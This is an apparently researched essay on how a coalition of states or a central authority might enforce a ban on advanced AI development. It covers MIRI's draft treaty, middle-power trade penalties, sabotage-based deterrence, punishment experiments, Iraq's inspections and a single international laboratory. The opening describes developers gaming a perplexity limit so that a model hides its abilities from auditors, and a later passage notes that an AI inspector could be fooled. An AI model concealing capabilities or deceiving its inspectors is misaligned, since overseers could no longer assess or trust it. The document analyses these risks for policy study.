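*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit: build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass every limit. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but there are probably subtler ones. Developers normally want high scores on tests of ability, but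 under a perplexity limit they would want their models to look worse than they are. Auditors would have to study the code and training data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

Two OpenAI models support Kaplan's point about what perplexity misses. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think today's models may already predict text well enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

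They also worry about discoveries that developers make but can't use while the limit is in force. A spy could steal them, or a company could break the agreement and use them to quickly get to where it would have been without the limit. Even so, they think the limit would do more good than harm, since the developers could improve it later and add other limits.

The greatest drawback for a coalition of states is that inspectors need the model to test its perplexity. The perplexity limit might help to regulate companies that have agreed to inspections, but it can't reveal a secret project. To find one, states would still have to search for chips, power and people.

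### Who would notice, and how soon?

The likely delay varies widely with the kind of experiment. The delays in this table are rough guesses, since nobody has yet tried to enforce such a ban.

| Banned experiment | Who would probably notice first | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-sized run at a secret site with 10,000 chips or more | American or Chinese intelligence | Weeks or months, perhaps before the run starts |
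| Run inside a declared data centre | Inspectors at the site | Days, if their devices work |
| Run of 10²⁴ operations on 100 hidden chips | Local police or a whistleblower | Months or years, perhaps after the run ends |
| Small experiments on better methods | A whistleblower or a spy | Years, if ever |
| Automated research on permitted models | Auditors who can read the logs | Days at an open company; unknown at a secret laboratory |

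A large secret site is probably the easiest to catch in time, because construction takes many months and satellites can see power lines and cooling equipment before the first chip arrives. A state might instead put 10,000 chips into an old factory that already has enough power. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters to check that they are still producing aluminium.

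Detection depends as much on who is cheating as on how large the run is. If a private group hides 100 chips, its government can search company records, question electricians and raid the building. If the government itself hides them, the coalition can't rely on the police and has to depend on foreign spies and on insiders willing to take a great risk.

Most members of the coalition would have to rely on what others told them. Under MIRI's treaty, the inspectorate would share everything it learned with the United States and China, but the treaty doesn't guarantee other members the same access. Under the nuclear test ban, by contrast, every member can receive the monitoring data. If Washington accused Beijing of running a secret data centre, other governments might be no better able to judge the claim than they were over Lop Nur.

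It would help to start counting chips early. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government AI sites probably didn't exist yet. If states counted chips before anyone had much reason to hide them, they would at least know roughly how many to look for later.

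## Could a coalition stop a state that broke an AI ban?

When a coalition finds a banned experiment, someone has to stop it before it succeeds. The UN Security Council took 14 years to impose sanctions over North Korea's plutonium, but a training run may last only a few months.

Three proposals aim to act faster. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that cuts violators off from AI chips and, as a last resort, destroys their hardware. Amadori and colleagues want middle powers to impose trade penalties, even on superpowers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects without any treaty.

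### Who would act?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to a state that had not joined. They would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The state could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how it used them, but members could also withdraw this access. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members, and offering supervised computing power and help with monitoring costs to countries that join.

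If a state broke the ban, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or bomb the hardware. Any member could act alone if it had "credible evidence" that a state was working towards superintelligence. It would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The United States and China, as the treaty's Executive Council, would review the attack afterwards. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to help with reasonable measures or at least not obstruct them.

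A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year it would hand over its chip-making machines and all but its smallest groups of AI chips, or disable them under supervision. Other members could still attack it later if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. North Korea, by contrast, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with immediate effect and kept its plutonium.

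Amadori and colleagues wrote their plan for countries that can't win the AI race themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place with no leading developer, but with a large enough market or enough influence to affect how companies offer their models. The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union and India together would narrowly qualify.

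Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. A country that did dangerous research outside an inspection system such as MIRI's would face targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty together, at thresholds announced in advance, so that they would share any retaliation. In extreme cases, they could also claim a right to use force in self-defence.

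Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI would have to expect any worried rival to wreck the attempt. The rival might begin by spying, then get an insider to tamper with the training data, then hack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, and eventually fire missiles at the data centre. Their proposals for denying chips are aimed at terrorists and small rogue states. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* explains that powerful nations can deter one another in various ways that don't work on terrorists.

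| Proposal | Who decides that a breach occurred | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The US and China together, or any member that acts alone | The US and China fund the inspectorate, exporters lose sales, and an attacker risks war |
| Middle-power plan | The members, using limits set in advance | Every member loses trade and may face retaliation |
| Sabotage | Each rival for itself | The attacker, if the target hits back |

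### A small state outside the agreement

A country outside the treaty that had 1,000 H100s and couldn't buy more would need over three years to do 10²⁶ operations, more than most of this year's Claude models took to train. The coalition would have plenty of time to respond.

Training time would shrink if methods kept improving. Suppose that each year a fifth of the country's chips fail but methods become three times as efficient. The country could then train an equally capable model in about 200 days if it waits two years, or in about 84 days if it waits three. Denying it chips would therefore delay it by only a few years. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that if the United States and China stopped without making anyone else stop, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. But if the treaty's ban on research worked, and the country found no better methods itself, training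 would take longer every year as its chips failed.

But the country might not need to train a model from scratch. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. The best of these are Chinese and only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It would take the imaginary country 28 hours to reach MIRI's limit for retraining such a model. Denying it chips would limit how far it could improve the model and how many copies it could run, but nobody could take the model back.

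A state that broke the ban could also recruit researchers from countries that had stopped the banned research. MIRI's draft would forbid members to fund, teach or otherwise help such research anywhere, and MIRI wants researchers who take part to face the risk of arrest even if they move abroad. That might deter most of them, but a secret project may need only a few.

The United States and China would both want to stop a country that broke the ban, just as the superpowers once shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If one of them protected the country, as Russia protected Syria, MIRI's draft agreement would still let the other act. That permission might not help against a country like North Korea, which could respond to an attack by striking Seoul.

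Without the superpowers, middle powers would find it harder to stop a state that broke the ban, since either superpower could keep supplying it with chips. Sabotage requires the least organisation because one capable state that feels threatened could carry it out alone, although several such states might each wait for another to take the risk.

### A member that cheats in secret

If other members discovered that an ordinary member was hiding a data centre, MIRI's draft would require the accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The draft allows another 24 hours for opening a site to inspectors, so the whole process could take about a week if the Executive Council decided quickly.

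That is fast enough to stop a run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 H100s, which takes nearly four months, if somebody notices early. With 100,000 H100s, the same run takes 12 days, so even a complaint on the first day would leave less than a week to stop it. Those chips could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three hours. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the point where they expect danger, so a state that had just crossed it might not have anything dangerous yet.

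The procedure works much less well if the United States or China cheats. Besides blocking the inspection, the accused country could veto a finding that it had broken the rules. Its rival would have to act alone, and could then block any finding that its attack was unjustified. Between the two superpowers, MIRI's enforcement is therefore close to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, plus inspectors and some rules about the use of force.

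The inspectors would still make a difference. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a system based on the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. A treaty that puts foreign inspectors in data centres would help each side see what the other is doing, and would make it easier to tell a banned experiment from an ordinary AI service before anyone attacked.

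A saboteur also doesn't have to prove its case. Hackers could corrupt a model or make its chips fail more often, and since training runs often go wrong anyway, the victim might blame bad luck. That would delay the project, but a state that doesn't know it has been attacked won't learn that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur. This seems right for a state deciding whether to start a project, if it knows that rivals sabotage such projects.

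Trade penalties are least suited to punishing secret cheating. Governments would have to justify a costly embargo to their own exporters, probably by publishing evidence, but many members might have no evidence beyond another country's claim. Inspectors suspected for years that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false, but they couldn't prove what was missing.

### A superpower that openly leaves

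If the United States or China announced it was leaving, the coalition would not need to detect a violation, but stopping that country would be far harder. A superpower with a million H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips, could do 10²⁸ operations in under four months, over a hundred times as many as most of this year's Claude models took to train.

MIRI's draft would require the departing superpower to spend 12 months giving up its chips. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to comply, and only the other superpower could realistically make it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft:

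- Each superpower could install switches in the other's data centres that let it permanently shut down the chips.
- Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- The coalition could put important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if a superpower left.

These measures could work within hours, which no embargo can do. But they would also let a hostile government shut down a rival's AI services, and a superpower planning to leave would look for ways to disable the switches first. If the coalition instead destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The world would also lose the permitted uses of AI.

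The middle-power plan is the only one of the three that tries to restrain a superpower through trade, and some middle powers have a lot of leverage. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and South Korea makes much of the memory. If all three stopped selling to the United States, American developers would have trouble replacing their chips, but the chips they already had would keep working for several years.

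The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that China would take about six months to catch up if the United States stopped alone. Chinese developers have been able to smuggle some chips and rent others abroad, so the short lag suggests that leaky controls cannot keep China far behind, but it doesn't show that a full embargo would fail.

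China also makes some notable AI chips of its own, according to Scher and colleagues, though MIRI considers its progress in copying the whole supply chain slow. China wouldn't need to match Taiwan's output to escape the ban. If its factories made the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in a year, those chips could do 10²⁶ operations every six days. An embargo would limit how widely China could use AI and how many experiments it could run, but it probably wouldn't stop a single high-priority project, even if China remained years behind in chip-making.

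Sabotage could work faster. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily protect a large project, because building a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long and makes cooling much harder. Rivals could also attack the site during construction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers what would happen if the United States raced ahead, and estimates the chance of each step:

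1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone (70 per cent).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but even if each step had a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all three happening would be only 73 per cent. Six months is also a short delay if the ban is meant to allow decades of safety research.

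### Could the United States break up a middle-power coalition?

The United States could pressure members of a middle-power coalition individually instead of retaliating against all of them. It could offer one country a trade deal for dropping out, threaten another with tariffs, and remind Taiwan that it might need American help against China.

Coalition members can share the cost of retaliation only while the coalition as a whole can afford it. Suppose the coalition has ten members and the United States threatens one of them with tariffs that would cost it 9 points. The other nine could keep it in the coalition by paying it 1 point each. But if the United States threatens all ten, nobody is left to compensate them.

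The first version of the plan did not address this problem. Its supporters now suggest very heavy penalties for members that drop out, although these could also discourage countries from joining. They also argue that a government will be hard to buy off if it believes the best outcome of a race is one superpower running the world. The argument is plausible, but few governments seem to hold that belief yet.

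A superpower that expects superintelligence within a few years may accept enormous economic losses to get it first. Amadori and colleagues agree that trade penalties may be too weak in that case, which is why the plan includes self-defence. But a threat by most middle powers to attack American or Chinese data centres would not be very convincing.

Other researchers advise middle powers against confrontation. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the United States needs middle powers to beat China, so they should help it and use that need to bargain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reports Leicht's view that middle powers' domestic regulation never did much to constrain the leading developers and is now counterproductive. Leicht is criticising regulation, so this doesn't show that cutting off chipmaking machines or memory would fail. A country can bargain with those supplies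 only if it is willing to withhold them, and bargaining and confrontation both depend on the same few countries.

### Could sabotage start a war?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a large data centre could look like the start of a wider attack. The data centre may also support banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Delaney adds that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, so missile strikes on each other's territory would be a drastic step.

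Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from building superintelligence, because no great power would sit by while a rival gained complete dominance. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses in advance, so that both sides recognise a cyberattack as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose putting data centres far from cities and improving the ability to disrupt AI projects with cyberattacks instead of missiles.

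An unrestricted race would be dangerous, but that doesn't mean both sides would stop at covert sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could make such sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missiles. A state that protected its models from theft and hacking could therefore make this system of deterrence more dangerous, even if it had no plan to dominate anyone.

MIRI's draft might reduce the danger, since members would have agreed beforehand that a limited attack on a banned project wasn't an act of aggression. It is hard to know whether a member would keep that promise if it were actually attacked. Its voters would see foreign missiles landing, and its generals would have to guess whether more were coming.

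### What if a state thinks it will win?

Punishment deters a state less if it expects to win the race, as the earlier calculation with a required success rate of 89 per cent showed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a moratorium can be in a superpower's interest. But a leader who thinks the experiment is safe and that victory would last forever may disagree.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) accepts this and concludes that deterrence isn't enough. It argues that some powerful people will always be tempted by unlimited wealth and power, so the coalition must make superintelligence impossible to build. It compares the coalition to alliances that rivals formed against a common enemy, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. At its peak, that war cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output,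 and MIRI expects a ban to cost much less.

Britain's wartime alliance with the Soviet Union shows that governments can make large sacrifices when they feel threatened, and can work with countries they hate. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when Churchill offered help. In an AI coalition, the danger would come partly from the members' own laboratories, and some members might still want the technology for themselves.

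Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their proposal doesn't require rivals to agree about the danger of losing control. China might sabotage an American project because it feared an accident, or because it feared the Americans would succeed. But fear of a rival's success can also encourage risk-taking. A government that thinks losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe may accept a high risk of catastrophe to avoid losing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red."

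Critics at RAND argue that sabotage may not deter a state, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that expects sabotage must spend money protecting its project and may choose less alarming research. Both would slow it down, though they might not stop a state that valued winning highly enough.

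### Who would believe the evidence?

Before anyone attacks a data centre, they need good reason to think it is breaking the ban. Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating fully automated AI research as a line that rivals should not cross. Today's developers are approaching that line gradually, by handing one task after another to AI, so it may never be obvious when a state has crossed it. Delaney also describes how a country could increase its computing power in steps too small to provoke a response.

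Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for a response. The United States has never said exactly how damaging a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. They want regular talks so that each side can explain what worries it. But two governments could look at the same automated laboratory and disagree about whether it was dangerous, whereas nearly everyone would recognise a blackout as an attack.

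States may also have little time to settle the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft, that automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to act on earlier and weaker signs, which would lead to more false alarms.

Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting. An AI could read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was following the rules, without revealing any secrets. But both governments would have to trust the AI, and each would worry that the other had found a way to fool it.

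A mistaken attack might go unpunished, and it might end the inspections that could prevent another. MIRI's draft allows the Executive Council to penalise an attacker that overreacts, but either superpower could veto a penalty against itself. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre by mistake, China would probably expel inspectors from all its other data centres.

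## Have central authorities enforced bans better?

No organisation has ever been able to compel every state, so nobody can test the case for a central authority as directly as the case for a coalition. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people punish one another with money at stake, and from the UN Security Council's attempt to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Punishment in the laboratory

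*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested Hobbes's claim that promises are worthless unless somebody can enforce them. In each round, students in groups of eight each divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. The pool was much like a fishery, in that it paid less per token as the group put more in. The group would earn most by putting in a total of 36 tokens, but theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64.

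When the students could neither talk nor punish, they overused the pool even more than theory predicted. Groups that could talk face to face agreed on limits and mostly kept them, although nobody enforced their promises. Other groups couldn't talk but could pay to fine one another. They overused the pool less, but spent so much on fines that they ended up worse off. The most successful groups talked first and chose their own system of fines. They earned 90 per cent of the maximum, even after paying the fines.

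Ostrom's team had earlier compared case studies of real fisheries and irrigation systems, many of them run by their users. They found no group that permanently ended cooperation after one breach, as the states do in the simple two-state game. Groups that lasted usually started with a small penalty and increased it for repeat offenders.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) tested whether people would punish strangers they would never meet again. They put 240 students into groups of four and reshuffled the groups after every round. Each student received 20 units and could keep them or contribute to a project that paid every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. If everybody contributed everything, each would finish with 32 units, but a student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything would finish with 44. In some rounds, students could spend one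 unit to take three from another student. About three-quarters of the students contributed at least 15 units in the last round with punishment, while about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it.

A single punisher can also work. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) had 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives play a similar game in which only one player, the monitor, could punish. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), the farmers contributed more when the experimenters appointed a monitor at random, and more still when the farmers elected the monitor by secret ballot. *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a paper on collective punishment, reports that in other research, punishment by peers generally works better than punishment by an outside authority, unless the group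 has elected the authority.

A central punisher may have an advantage when the evidence is unclear. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) compared punishment by peers with punishment by a central punisher, and varied how accurately players could see what others had contributed. With perfect information or almost none, groups did about equally well under either system. With moderately unreliable information, peer punishment escalated and wasted a lot of money, though it also kept cooperation going for longer. Peers often punished people who had cooperated, but central punishers did not. These results give some support for letting one body judge unclear evidence about a data centre.

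Experiments have had mixed results on whether groups will create a central authority voluntarily. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could give their power to punish to somebody else. Cooperative players who didn't want to punish gave it to those who did, and their groups kept cooperating where ordinary peer punishment had failed. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012), however, groups of uncooperative people cooperated under strict rules imposed by the experimenters, but not when they could vote on the rules. States that distrust one another may be more like the uncooperative groups, and they have no outside party to impose rules on them.

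Weak central enforcement can be worse than none. In an experiment in Colombia, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) let people in five villages discuss how much to take from an imaginary forest. In five other villages, they replaced discussion with a limit, a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round, and a fine for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the limit took more than those who could talk.

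These results show that people often punish cheats at their own expense, and that they respond better to an authority they have chosen. They are much weaker evidence about states. The players risked small sums, and none of them could win a permanent advantage. More importantly, the experimenter collected every fine automatically, so a player couldn't refuse to pay, hide the money or attack the monitor. Even the experiments on punishment by peers therefore relied on a central authority to collect the fines, and the experiments on central punishers didn't test the hardest part of building one, which is making players comply.

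### Iraq, 1991–2003

The Security Council came unusually close to central enforcement in Iraq. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its work on nuclear weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Severe economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new commission called UNSCOM handled the rest. Inspectors could enter any site without warning, remove documents, install cameras, and fly over the country in their own helicopters and an American spy plane.

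Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That September, Iraqi officials trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents on the nuclear programme.

By the end of 1998 the inspectors had nevertheless dismantled the nuclear programme and supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq had also destroyed many weapons on its own in the summer of 1991, to hide how much it had owned. It kept few records of this, so it later had trouble proving that the weapons were gone.

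Full access did not guarantee quick detection. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until July 1995, when inspectors presented evidence that it had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with germs only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August. The inspectors took more than four years to uncover the programme, and they still learned some of it from a defector, much as Western governments had with the Soviet germ programme.

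By then the Council was dividing. Ordinary Iraqis were suffering under the sanctions, and France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to relax them. France and Russia also hoped for oil contracts and repayment of Iraqi debts. But the United States said in 1997 that it would not agree to lift sanctions just because Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, which gave Saddam much less reason to cooperate. Meanwhile, Iraq was collecting illegal payments from companies in a UN programme that let it sell oil to buy food. An independent inquiry later put the total at about $1.8 billion.

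In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing it and withdrew its inspectors. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days without a new Security Council vote. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. Within weeks of the bombing, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam's security forces. Iraq had always suspected this, which helps explain the obstruction that Coe and Vaynman describe.

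The Council briefly reunited in November 2002, while American troops were gathering near Iraq, and voted 15 to 0 for tougher inspections. Inspectors returned and made about 700 visits in less than four months. They destroyed around 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range but found no active programme to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The inspectors asked for more time, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 after failing to get the Council's approval.

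The occupying powers then sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to search for the weapons. In 2004 the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and no longer had a nuclear or biological weapons programme, though Saddam had hoped to restart some of the work after sanctions ended. Soldiers found old chemical shells, but no hidden arsenal. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

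Iraq is therefore good evidence that intrusive inspections backed by heavy pressure can disarm an unwilling state. Syria, where inspectors had less power, kept some of its chemical weapons for another decade. But the pressure on Iraq came from a few governments with armies and large markets, and the Council lost control when those governments disagreed. It could not persuade the United States, its strongest member, that the ban had worked, or stop it from going to war. The Council also could not have treated the United States or China as it treated Iraq, because both have a veto and neither has just lost a war, as Iraq had.

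### Do treaties with penalties work better?

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a meta-analysis they published with colleagues in 2022. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail to be combined statistically, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier.

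Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. The researchers found no significant benefit from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or the sea. Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

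This finding supports having penalties, but it doesn't show that one body must be able to compel everybody. An "enforcement mechanism" here means that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty, so a treaty can qualify if its members can expel a cheat from its institutions. The coalitions that run the chemical weapons ban and the ozone treaty have powers of this sort. Trade treaties worked whether they had penalties or not, perhaps because governments wanted the trade anyway. Treaties negotiated by small groups also tended to do better, which is encouraging for a ban that would depend mainly on two countries.

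The finding about oversight is harder to reconcile with what inspectors achieved in Iraq and elsewhere. One likely explanation is that "oversight" covers very different activities, from a committee reading governments' reports on human rights to a team counting nerve-gas shells.

Countries choose which treaties to join, so these comparisons can also mislead. The meta-analysis linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed the convention for diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences for breaking it. Governments may also accept penalties mostly in treaties they already intend to keep, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Poirier and Hoffman say the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

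### One laboratory for the world

The most developed proposal for central control of AI resembles the 1946 plan for an atomic authority. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only a single international laboratory be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a compute threshold. The paper suggests 10²⁴ operations, the limit MIRI later chose.

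MAGIC would first build models about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and would move to more powerful ones only if that worked. If it couldn't prove a model was safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its staff would accept close monitoring and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. Member states would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which would give countries with no chance of winning the race a reason to join.

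Unlike an outright ban, a monopoly would give governments a lawful way to get the benefits of advanced AI, so they might be less tempted to cheat. But that works only if they trust MAGIC to share those benefits, and sharing would not satisfy a government that wants a military lead over its rivals.

MAGIC also has no means of stopping anyone else. Under the proposal, each member would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block large training runs, and would check that other members did the same. Members would deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the arrangement to grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries. They explicitly leave aside whether this is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it.

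So MAGIC would centralise the permitted work and leave enforcement to a coalition. If China ran a secret project, MAGIC's scientists might be the best at recognising it, but other governments would still have to find the site and decide whether to attack it. Cloud companies' records wouldn't help if the project used the Chinese government's own chips. To stop depending on other governments, MAGIC would need its own inspectors and armed forces, or control over every advanced chip in the world.

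### What could go wrong with a central authority?

The more power an authority has, the more there is to gain by capturing it. A great power could fill its senior posts, bribe its staff or threaten the country that hosts it. A sole developer like MAGIC would be especially valuable to capture, because whoever took it over would also get the world's best AI, and all competing laboratories would already have closed.

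An authority can also become corrupt without a takeover. *Punishment*, a review of research on why people and animals punish, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from the punishments. An AI authority could likewise pay its inspectors a fixed salary and give seized chips to someone else. That would deal with petty corruption, but probably not with officials who wanted power more than money.

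Honest officials can make mistakes too, and under a monopoly nobody can correct them. The US government misjudged the size of Soviet nuclear tests for years, but seismologists outside the government could study the same shock waves and dispute its estimates. If the only people allowed to study advanced AI wrongly concluded that a model was safe, no outside laboratory would have the experience to show the mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories that direct their own research, though this would be somewhat less secure.

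The worst possibility is a permanent tyranny. *Singleton*, an online essay on world government, argues that a stable global dictatorship with modern surveillance would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived. Its tentative reading of history is fairly hopeful, because dictatorships have generally not been very stable. But past dictatorships had foreign rivals and subjects who could sometimes flee, and a world government would have neither check. The essay also finds no good example of a large, modern and isolated democracy to learn from. One reader added that a world government might not bring safety either, since it could still face terrorism, revolutions and wars of secession.

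A coalition could still lead to tyranny. If it misses a secret project that succeeds, the state behind the project might gain a decisive advantage and rule everybody else without their consent. An authority created by treaty would at least start with rules about who ran it and what it could do. But tyranny under a coalition would require a project to escape detection and succeed, while an authority would have its power from the first day.

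The choice between a coalition and a central authority depends on how much the authority would reduce the risk of a catastrophic breach, and how likely it is to become a permanent tyranny. As a rough example, suppose the world needs a ban for 30 years. If a coalition has a 1 per cent chance each year of a breach that ends in catastrophe, the chance over the whole period is 26 per cent. If a central authority would cut the annual chance to 0.2 per cent, the chance over 30 years falls to 6 per cent. Assuming a permanent tyranny would be just as bad as the catastrophe, the authority is safer as long as its chance of becoming one is below about 0.8 per cent a year.

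But the authority may outlive the need for it, because powerful institutions seldom dissolve themselves. If it lasted 100 years, the chance of tyranny would have to stay below about 0.24 per cent a year. If it only halved the risk of a breach, instead of cutting it by four-fifths, the limit would fall to about 0.15 per cent. Nobody knows these numbers, but a central authority would have to be much better than a coalition at preventing breaches to justify even a small annual risk of permanent tyranny. It could probably respond faster, but it is less clear that it would be much better at finding a hundred chips in an office building.
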